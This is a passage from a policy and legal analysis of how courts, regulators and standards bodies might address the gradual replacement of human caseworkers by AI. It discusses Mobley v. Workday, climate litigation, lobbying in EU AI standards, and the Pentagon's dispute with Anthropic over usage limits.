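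Timing also makes this kind of harm hard to challenge. In the first year of the cuts little has gone wrong, so a claim looks speculative. By the tenth year the caseworkers have left and most deadlines have passed. In England, a claimant must normally seek judicial review promptly and within three months of the decision. An agency that cuts 18 posts a year for ten years makes ten small decisions, each with its own deadline, and the last is no worse than the first. American claimants can't easily treat the series as one decision either. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group challenge a federal land "program" that consisted of about 1,250 separate decisions. The group had to challenge particular decisions that injured its members.

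Employment law has an exception for years of insults that are each too minor to sue over but together make a workplace abusive. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court treated such a series as a single unlawful practice, so the employee can sue over all of it if at least one incident falls within the deadline. This reasoning works because the law forbids the accumulated result. To use it against the agencies, a claimant would need a law that forbids an agency from becoming unable to work without its software.

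Causation gets harder to prove as more agencies make cuts. Each of the fifty accounts for only 2% of the lost posts and can truthfully say that experienced caseworkers would still be scarce without its cuts. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss a similar "many hands" problem with AI agents, where responsibility is fragmented among the companies that build and run a system. Courts have sometimes divided liability among many defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court heard claims from women who said that a drug their mothers took in pregnancy had given them cancer or put them at risk of it, but who couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. But the women alleged that every manufacturer had done wrong by selling a dangerous drug, and the fifty agencies haven't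 committed a wrong for which a court could divide responsibility.

A claimant would also have to prove the loss by comparing what staff can do now with what they could do before, which the agencies probably never measured. Agencies could produce the evidence by planting errors and running drills without the software, but one that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to. Many people also don't know that software was involved. Experts cited in a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, suggest that this is why few job applicants have sued over AI screening. A defendant may not have to reveal much, either. In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) describe two recent cases which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether it used AI.

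Finally, the claimant has to ask for something a judge can order. A judge can tell one agency to reconsider one file, but restoring 9,000 posts at $80,000 each would cost $720 million a year, and the order would have to bind fifty agencies that may answer to different governments. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue orders broader than the claimants need. That makes it more important for people with similar complaints to sue together.

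### Mobley v. Workday

The main American attempt to combine many automated decisions into one case concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

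American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company can be such an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this by claiming that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

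At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to consider a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who have no idea. Those employers would not be discriminating on purpose, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no basis for treating software differently from a human agent, since employers could then escape the law by moving hiring, firing and pay decisions to outside programs. The published version, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), lists several of Mobley's theories that failed, including the claim that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

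The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. For age discrimination claims, federal law lets people opt in to a "collective". In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had objected that employers use its features in different ways and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin thought the applicants shared one important question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages older people. If it does, they all competed on unequal terms, however much weight a particular employer gave the recommendations.

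Workday also warned that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice". This is encouraging for anyone challenging a diffuse harm, because defendants often argue that a problem is too big for a court. But at this stage a judge asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible, and examines them more closely once both sides have exchanged evidence.

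More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 Lin also let most of the claims under California law go ahead, even for people who live and applied for work elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. In September the applicants asked her to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates (Duane Morris). They also say that the case is too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic, Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

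Private claimants can expect less help from the federal government than they once had. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in his case against Workday, but in April 2025 President Trump told the agency and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private claimants can still use the theory, but HR Dive reports that Workday argues the age statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share.

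On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the collective. Its arguments, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them, match several of the obstacles the fifty agencies would raise:

- There is no evidence that the AI features scored most of the 15,000 people at all, so they haven't shown an injury traceable to Workday.
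- Recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to ask job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that did not.

Personal accounts of rejection can't show whether a hiring tool slightly reduces older applicants' chances. Suppose a tool lowers an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 4%. If she applies for 100 jobs, she can expect four interviews instead of five, and she would never notice the difference. Across a million such applications, older people would lose 10,000 interviews. Only statistics on scores and ages could detect an effect of that size or rule it out, so the missing age data is a serious problem for the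 applicants.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the 15,000 claims but leave people free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few of them would be likely to do so. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

A shared supplier, which financial supervisors treat as a risk, helps claimants here. If all fifty benefits agencies used one company's software, applicants could try to sue that company once instead of fifty agencies. They would need a statute that covers agents, as the employment laws do, and evidence that the software disadvantages a protected group. Because the claim would be about bias, software that treated every group alike could replace all 10,000 caseworkers without giving anyone a claim under Mobley's theory.

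### What climate cases could offer

Climate change also builds up from many acts that are lawful on their own, and some courts have found ways to address it. In *Urgenda* (2019), an environmental foundation sued the Dutch government for doing too little to cut emissions. The government replied that the Netherlands produces a very small share of the world's emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court held that each country must do its part, and upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of a wider interest, so no individual had to show that Dutch emissions had injured them in particular.

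The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to standing in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was not protecting them from the effects of climate change, such as heatwaves. The court rejected the four women's complaints because none had shown that she was affected severely enough, but it let the association bring its case without requiring its members to meet that test. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not set a proper limit on its total emissions.

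Association standing would help applicants to the fifty agencies, because no single applicant can complain about the loss of 9,000 caseworkers, but a group that represents applicants might. A court could use the Dutch reasoning to reject an agency's argument that it is responsible for only 2% of the problem. Both courts left the government to choose its own measures, so a judge would not have to decide how many people each agency should hire.

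Delegation would be hard for a judge to measure because it has no common unit and no agreed level at which it becomes dangerous. Judges can add up emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the Dutch court could take its 25% figure from a range that international reports and negotiations had already established. The judges in both cases also relied on a serious threat to life, health and well-being. The European court stressed that climate change has special features, and it may not be willing to extend its rule on standing to welfare administration.

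American courts have been much less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by 21 young people. The court accepted that the government had helped cause concrete injuries to some of them, but held that a judge could not order and supervise a national plan to end the use of fossil fuels. A lawsuit seeking a national plan to restore human caseworkers would probably meet the same objection.

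### Cumulative-effects review

Environmental law also provides a way to examine accumulated harm before it occurs. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions in advance. Regulations issued in 1978 told them to include cumulative effects, which can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" by different people over time.

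Suppose a similar rule covered staffing, and the last of the fifty agencies proposed to cut 180 posts. That is only 1.8% of the original 10,000, but the other agencies have already cut 8,820. The plan would therefore remove about 15% of the remaining 1,180 caseworkers, and a review of cumulative effects would have to report that figure. The agency could still go ahead, because the Act requires agencies to study harm, not to avoid it.

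The American version of this duty has shrunk. The first Trump administration removed cumulative effects from the regulations in 2020, the Biden administration restored them in 2022, and in 2025 the White House council that had issued the regulations withdrew all of them. In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal regulator for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. The Supreme Court held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on such questions. Agencies may still consider cumulative effects, but courts are now less likely to require them to do so. EU law still requires developers of many large projects to consider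 how their effects add to those of other existing or approved projects.

These statutes protect the environment, so nobody could use them against a benefits agency, but their method would be fairly easy to copy. Canada's impact assessments and the US memorandum on high-impact AI already require agencies to assess systems one at a time. Either government could add questions about how many other agencies depend on the same system and how many people could still do the work without it. A single agency wouldn't know the answers, so a central office would have to collect them.

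### Harms that seem beyond these institutions

Some parts of gradual delegation look impossible to challenge even with better rules on standing and evidence. Five are worth examining because a few are easier to challenge than they first appear.

Private companies are generally free to replace people with software. A bank can replace its loan department this way as long as it still treats each applicant lawfully. But some laws require companies to disclose or discuss their plans. California's new layoff notices will list the jobs that employers automate. German employers must consult their works council, a body elected by staff, about plans to use AI in work processes. The council can delay a plan and suggest alternatives, but it has no general veto over automation.

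Courts usually can't address the loss of human skill because no one has a right to other people's abilities. The caseworkers who retired have no legal claim, and an applicant can't sue on the ground that her caseworker never learned to assess an application without software. Regulators and buyers with enough authority can do more. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it is concerned that constant use of autopilot weakens their skills. A purchasing office could similarly require caseworkers to decide some applications without the software. Aviation regulators had the advantage that crashes made the danger obvious.

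There is no one to sue over the total share of decisions made by machines, because no agency controls it and no law limits it. Nobody measures it either, although Kulveit and colleagues recommend that researchers start. Government inventories are a partial substitute, but they count systems rather than decisions, so a program that decides ten cases a year counts the same as one that decides 400,000. If agencies had to report how many decisions their systems made and how many of those a person changed, the public could at least follow the trend, but a court or regulator would still need a law that sets out how to respond.

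The fourth harm, which Kulveit and colleagues fear most from automation of the state, is that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes will neglect them. This harm seems the hardest to challenge. Nothing unlawful happens when tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies, and federal courts rarely let taxpayers object to how a government raises its money. In *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), the Supreme Court refused to hear Ohio taxpayers who opposed a tax break for a carmaker. A public budget office could report each year how much revenue depends on people's work. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, so a large shift would be visible in the figures. But only a legislature could respond by changing taxes or giving citizens new powers.

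Competition between countries limits every institution described so far, because none of them has authority over all the competitors. A court can order its own government to keep human officials, but that government may then worry that a rival will work faster or spend less. Access to a large market gives regulators some influence abroad. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act covers suppliers from any country that sell AI systems in the EU, as well as systems whose output people use there. A Californian company may therefore build better oversight tools for all its customers. But the Act can't stop a foreign government from replacing its officials with AI. Governments would have to agree on limits, and each would want a way to check that the others complied.

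## Who has influence where few people watch?

Working through courts, regulators and standards bodies means taking part in committee meetings, comment periods and settlement talks that newspapers seldom cover. People who favour open politics expect organised business to do well there, because it can send experts for years while voters pay little attention. Research on company law, US regulation and technical standards mostly supports this expectation. But a few persistent outsiders can also have more say in a small venue than in a national election.

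### Culpepper on company takeovers

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on whether one company can buy another against its managers' wishes, a subject few voters follow. He traced how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ended up with different rules, partly by interviewing people involved. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, he concluded that neither the party in government nor coalitions of interest groups accounted for the differences. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition.

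Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, rather than to campaign donations. Managers also sit on the committees that write the first draft of rules. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members included representatives of pension funds and the stock exchange, but not of unions. Companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Culpepper points out that this outcome suited the managers, who mainly wanted to protect their defences against hostile takeovers, although scholars of corporate finance treat it as a failure of self-regulation.

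A voluntary code on human review could turn out the same way. Software suppliers could readily accept forty recommendations on training and documentation if none limited how many caseworkers a customer may cut.

Culpepper expects business to lose influence as the public pays more attention to an issue. Reporters then have a reason to learn the technical details, and politicians can win votes by opposing companies. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) gives the example of executive pay in Switzerland, where 67.9% of voters backed a 2013 initiative against "fat-cat salaries" despite opposition from business. Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs.

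Companies can also lose some of their advantage when they disagree with one another. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that handing an issue to a committee of experts favours business, and that when the public pays little attention to the issue, few people will challenge this unless businesses are divided.

Business can win even when an issue gets publicity. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss companies helped defeat a higher inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave, and how German banks won looser capital requirements with a noisy campaign about credit for small firms. They also think disputes over technical standards are relatively unlikely to become prominent.

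A scandal can change that, at least for a while. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the private data of up to 87 million Facebook users, while a control group read a neutral article about a retailer. Among those who read about the scandal, strong support for regulating technology companies rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% among progressives.

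The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a legislature would have acted. Scandals also need a shocking act and someone to blame. Robodebt had both, but a benefits agency that doesn't replace retiring caseworkers has neither.

### Galanter on people who keep coming back to court

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter made a related argument about courts in his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and government departments, from "one-shotters", who may go to court once in their lives. A repeat player knows the procedure, has lawyers ready and can risk losing some cases. It can also "play for rules" by settling cases that might set a bad precedent for it and fighting those likely to set a good one.

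Suppose 20 applicants can prove that the invented benefits agency's 4.8-minute reviews are unlawful. Paying each of them the $6,000 she is owed would cost the agency $120,000. If a ruling instead led it to restore just 18 of the 180 lost posts, at $80,000 each, it would pay $1.44 million a year. The agency therefore has good reason to settle with these 20 and go to trial against applicants with weaker evidence. Those who settle get their money, but later applicants find only judgments that favour the agency.

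The Australian government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on Robodebt, which had this effect whatever the motive. But Victoria Legal Aid could bring another case because it was also a repeat player. Galanter suggested that weaker parties organise into groups that can plan litigation over many years.

He called his argument speculation, and later tests gave it moderate support. In a 1987 study of a century of decisions by 16 American state supreme courts, Stanton Wheeler and colleagues found that stronger parties had only a modest advantage. Such studies may understate the problem because they leave out cases that an agency settles to avoid a precedent.

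### Comments and meetings at US agencies

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 proposed US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the total. The rules attracted fewer than 60 comments each on average, so the findings apply best to rules that got little public attention.

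In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. An agency has to answer detailed comments for its rule to survive in court. Judicial review helps rejected applicants get reasons for the decision, but it therefore also rewards companies that can afford to send an agency hundreds of pages of technical objections.

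Companies can also influence important rules when the White House reviews them through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee, which found that more lobbying there was associated with larger changes to rules, and that the process tended to favour business. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation, but the result is consistent with the other studies.

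Other groups can have influence too. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A disability charity, a caseworkers' union and a taxpayers' group might therefore achieve more with a joint comment on the benefits agency than any could alone. Asking legislators for help is less promising. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but that those members disproportionately sided with private interests.

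Evidence about AI is thinner. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on. The interviews record experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies succeed. Agenda-setting would matter a great deal for delegation, because people can comment on a staffing rule only after an agency proposes it.

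### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe for *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of private international rule-making. They found that influence over international product standards depends on how well a country's own standards system keeps companies informed and represents them abroad. European countries typically have one main standards body, while the United States has many competing ones. European companies therefore often heard about proposals earlier and influenced them more, even though American companies had a huge home market.

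Large American companies can gain some influence over the EU's AI standards by joining several of the national standards bodies that form positions and vote on them. A multinational with offices in Paris, Berlin and Dublin can join all three countries' bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites an expert who said that people from seven countries had once voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager".

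CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on Joint Technical Committee 21, which drafts the AI standards, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part. It added others whom participants had named in posts, and found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
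| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group could not confirm every membership, and the European Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If the number was 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the business share would fall from 55% to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to 68%. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their work on LinkedIn. Some national committees publish member lists, which are firmer evidence. More than half of the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands came from industry, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

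In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry made up the majority of the committee, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. By February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it was citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The answers are on a platform that the public can't access, so outsiders can't check how many people responded or whether "independents" included consultants.

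Membership numbers are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write the standards. Small companies have complaints similar to those of campaigners. Kilian and colleagues report that participation and influence on the committees are unbalanced.

### What a few outsiders can achieve

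If only five people write a standard, one determined outsider can influence it. Civil-society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had strengthened the drafts' protection of fundamental rights. The best example concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. According to the Observatory's investigation, large technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it under the AI Act. Experts on the committee objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes instead of its products. Its concept of risk would also have let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

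The objectors largely won. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management, and the committee wrote a European standard instead. The dispute delayed that work by more than a year, and some participants suspected the delay was deliberate. The text of the Act supported the objectors, because it concerns risks to health, safety and rights. A campaigner who wanted agencies to remain able to work without software would have no such text to cite.

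EU law also gives outsiders some help. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The EU pays four organisations to represent these interests, and all four follow the AI work. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on making the process more inclusive.

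These organisations can argue for changes but can't vote on the standards. Their budgets are also small. The EU gives the trade unions' representatives an average of €366,000 a year for work on all standards, from machinery to AI. The Commission says EU money covers most of the four organisations' costs, but acknowledges that the long process and a shortage of skills still make it hard for them to take part.

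People without a seat on the standards committee can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a member country may do so without joining a standards body. But by then the committee has settled much of the draft's structure, so a comment that requires a new clause is harder to accept than one that corrects a number.

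### The 2024 ruling on access to standards

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, so people have often had to pay to read standards that support EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the two non-profits, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

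In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It says a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. On that reading, a lawyer for a refused applicant could read the finished standard on human oversight but could not find out who had asked the committee to remove a minimum review time.

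The Commission may not be able to find out either. The committee's platform shows officials which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, notes that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness. Her office's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), records no outcome.

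### Better rules and weaker rules

Influence isn't necessarily harmful. Companies know how their products work, and a committee without them could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet. Yackee and Yackee show that business comments changed rules, but we can't tell from this whether the changes corrected mistakes or removed protections.

Suppose a regulator proposes that caseworkers must spend at least 15 minutes on each benefits file, which would take about 63 of them. The supplier might respond in several ways:

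- It points out that a file can stay open while nobody reads it, and suggests that the agency also test reviewers with planted errors. This improves the rule, because an agency that only pretended to comply would now fail.
- It asks the regulator to replace "must" with "should". This weakens the rule, because an agency with 20 caseworkers would now pass.
- It asks for the minimum to apply only when the software recommends refusal. If that happens in 160,000 cases, the agency needs 25 caseworkers instead of 63.

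The request to cover only refusals is the hardest to judge. It directs scarce time to the people with the most to lose, so someone who cares only about wrongful refusals might welcome it. But it would also eliminate 38 posts, which matters to someone who wants the agency to keep its skills. Whether an edit improves a rule depends partly on the rule's purpose, so the rule should state that purpose before anyone negotiates the details.

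A regulator could check each proposed edit by asking which agencies would fail the old draft but pass the new one. It could also publish every edit with the name and employer of the person who proposed it. US agencies already publish most comments on their rules, but the European AI committee's working papers are confidential.

### When supplier and buyer both want automation

Buyers often keep suppliers in check. An agency wants low prices, access to test results and the right to end the contract, while the supplier would rather avoid all three. When they sit on the same committee, each has reason to look for clauses that favour the other.

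The supplier and the buyer have no conflict over replacing staff, because the supplier sells more software and the benefits agency saves $14.4 million a year in salaries. Culpepper's exception for divided businesses therefore gives little protection here. This shared interest may also help explain why the US purchasing memorandum M-25-22 protects agencies from being locked in to one supplier but has no term on human fallback. Buyers clearly benefit from avoiding lock-in, but a fallback would cost them money every year.

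The applicants have good reason to oppose these cuts, but they are unorganised. Legal charities can act for them in court, as they did in Idaho and Australia, though few can also spend years on a standards committee.

Caseworkers are easier to organise. Culpepper accepts that strong unions can use quiet politics too, citing research on Denmark, where union leaders and employers made deals away from public view. But a union mainly represents its current members, and none of them loses a job when the agency doesn't replace someone who retires. The union might accept such cuts in return for higher pay. If it changed its mind after ten years, it would represent 20 caseworkers instead of 200.

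## What happens when quiet measures become politically visible?

Suppose a regulator required the invented benefits agency to spend at least 15 minutes on each file. The agency would need 43 more caseworkers, at a cost of about $3.4 million a year, or less than $9 for each of the 400,000 applicants. Few applicants would hear of the rule, but the agency's managers, the finance ministry and the software supplier would notice it immediately.

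The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied such reactions in *Countermobilization* (2023). Earlier research focused on how policies create supporters, as Social Security did among American pensioners. Patashnik argues that policies can also create opponents by imposing losses, going further than people will accept, or threatening arrangements they are strongly attached to. He thinks political polarisation has made such backlash more common in the United States.

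A good example is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which gave older Americans better insurance against large medical bills. Better-off pensioners had to pay a surtax of up to $800 a year, and many of them already had similar cover from former employers. They protested so effectively that Congress repealed most of the act less than eighteen months after it became law.

Concentrated costs and organised losers both contributed to that repeal. A partisan label adds to the risk because a new government may cancel a measure it associates with its opponents, whatever the measure does. The risk also depends on how many people have to agree to the cancellation. If one official can undo a rule with a signature, even mild opposition may be enough to end it.

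These conditions create a problem for anyone trying to slow delegation. Planting errors in the benefits agency's files would take its staff 160 hours a year, so few people would campaign against it. A minimum number of caseworkers would do much more to preserve skills, but it would cost millions and give the agency a strong reason to oppose it.

### Do court rulings provoke backlash?

The legal historian Michael Klarman argued in a 1994 article that *Brown v. Board of Education* initially set back racial moderation in the American South. White voters turned to politicians who promised to resist desegregation, and moderates lost office or changed their positions. Some of the politicians who had promised resistance then used violence against civil rights demonstrators. Viewers elsewhere saw the violence on television, and support grew for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. On this account, the ruling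 helped end segregation largely through the reaction against it.

Klarman later found a similar pattern in disputes over same-sex marriage. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in favour of it in 2003, and the next year thirteen other states amended their constitutions to ban it.

Critics doubt that court rulings caused a backlash. Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel (2011) showed that conflict over abortion was already growing before *Roe v. Wade*. The Catholic Church was campaigning against liberal state laws, and Richard Nixon's strategists saw the issue as a way to win Catholic voters in 1972. Benjamin Bishin and colleagues (2016) used experiments and surveys around the Supreme Court's 2013 marriage rulings to look for a backlash in public opinion on gay rights, and found no evidence of one.

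That result doesn't fully refute Klarman, because a ruling can mobilise people who already oppose a change without altering average opinion. But it suggests that advocates should worry less about offending the public and more about who has the money and organisation to respond. A ruling on how a benefits agency reviews its files would probably anger few voters. If it required the agency to hire hundreds more staff, however, ministers might ask the legislature to overturn it.

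### Federal guidance withdrawn in 2025

US agencies withdrew or replaced much of their AI guidance within four months of President Trump's return to office:

- On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he ordered a review of the policies that agencies had adopted under it, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda.
- On 27 January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed documents from its website that explained how discrimination law applies to hiring software.
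- On 3 April OMB replaced its memoranda on using and buying AI.
- On 12 May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Some were more than ten years old.

The EEOC's documents were easy to remove because the commissioners had never voted on them. That same week Trump dismissed two commissioners, which left the agency without the quorum it needed for formal votes. Its acting chair, Andrea Lucas, also opposed the agency's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, but she could not rescind it alone because the commissioners had adopted it by vote. The guidance stayed in effect for another year, until the commission, which had a quorum again, voted to rescind it in January 2026.

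The consumer bureau said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies. It is reasonable to object to guidance that works like a rule but has not gone through public comment. Regulation B, which requires lenders to explain credit refusals, was harder to change than guidance. When the bureau wanted to amend other parts of the regulation in November 2025, it had to publish a proposal and invite comments.

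OMB kept its main safeguards, such as testing, but dropped individual notice and the list of decisions that AI may not make alone. Agencies also still have to publish inventories of their AI systems. Trump had ordered the inventories in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later, so they had support from both parties.

Little of this looks like backlash in Patashnik's sense. If employers had organised against the EEOC's documents, we would expect complaints about those documents and a decision directed at them. Instead, the new administration revoked many policies at once, including some that had nothing to do with AI. The partisan label did matter, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. But the main cause was a change of government, and less publicity would probably not have saved the documents.

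### Attempts to override state AI laws

The campaign against state laws fits the theory better. Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. Technology companies and business groups objected to its costs, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and business groups continued to press for a narrower law.

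Some opponents of state AI laws turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers and weaken the United States in competition with China. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it. State officials from both parties protested, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

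The clause was itself a quiet measure, and it failed because it attracted attention. Its supporters then organised more openly. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a new political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer that supports more regulation, gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

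After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It created a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court or Congress. Trump also asked for a draft federal statute, but it was to exempt states' rules on how they buy and use AI themselves, so a state could still require its benefits agency to keep enough trained staff. Illinois and California passed their new AI laws in 2026 despite the order.

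### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most prominent dispute over an AI contract term began with two limits in Anthropic's usage policy. US defence agencies have used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human control.

Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or switch off a model after delivery. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

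In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from sensitive contracts, or he might use a defence production law to force it to provide Claude without limits.

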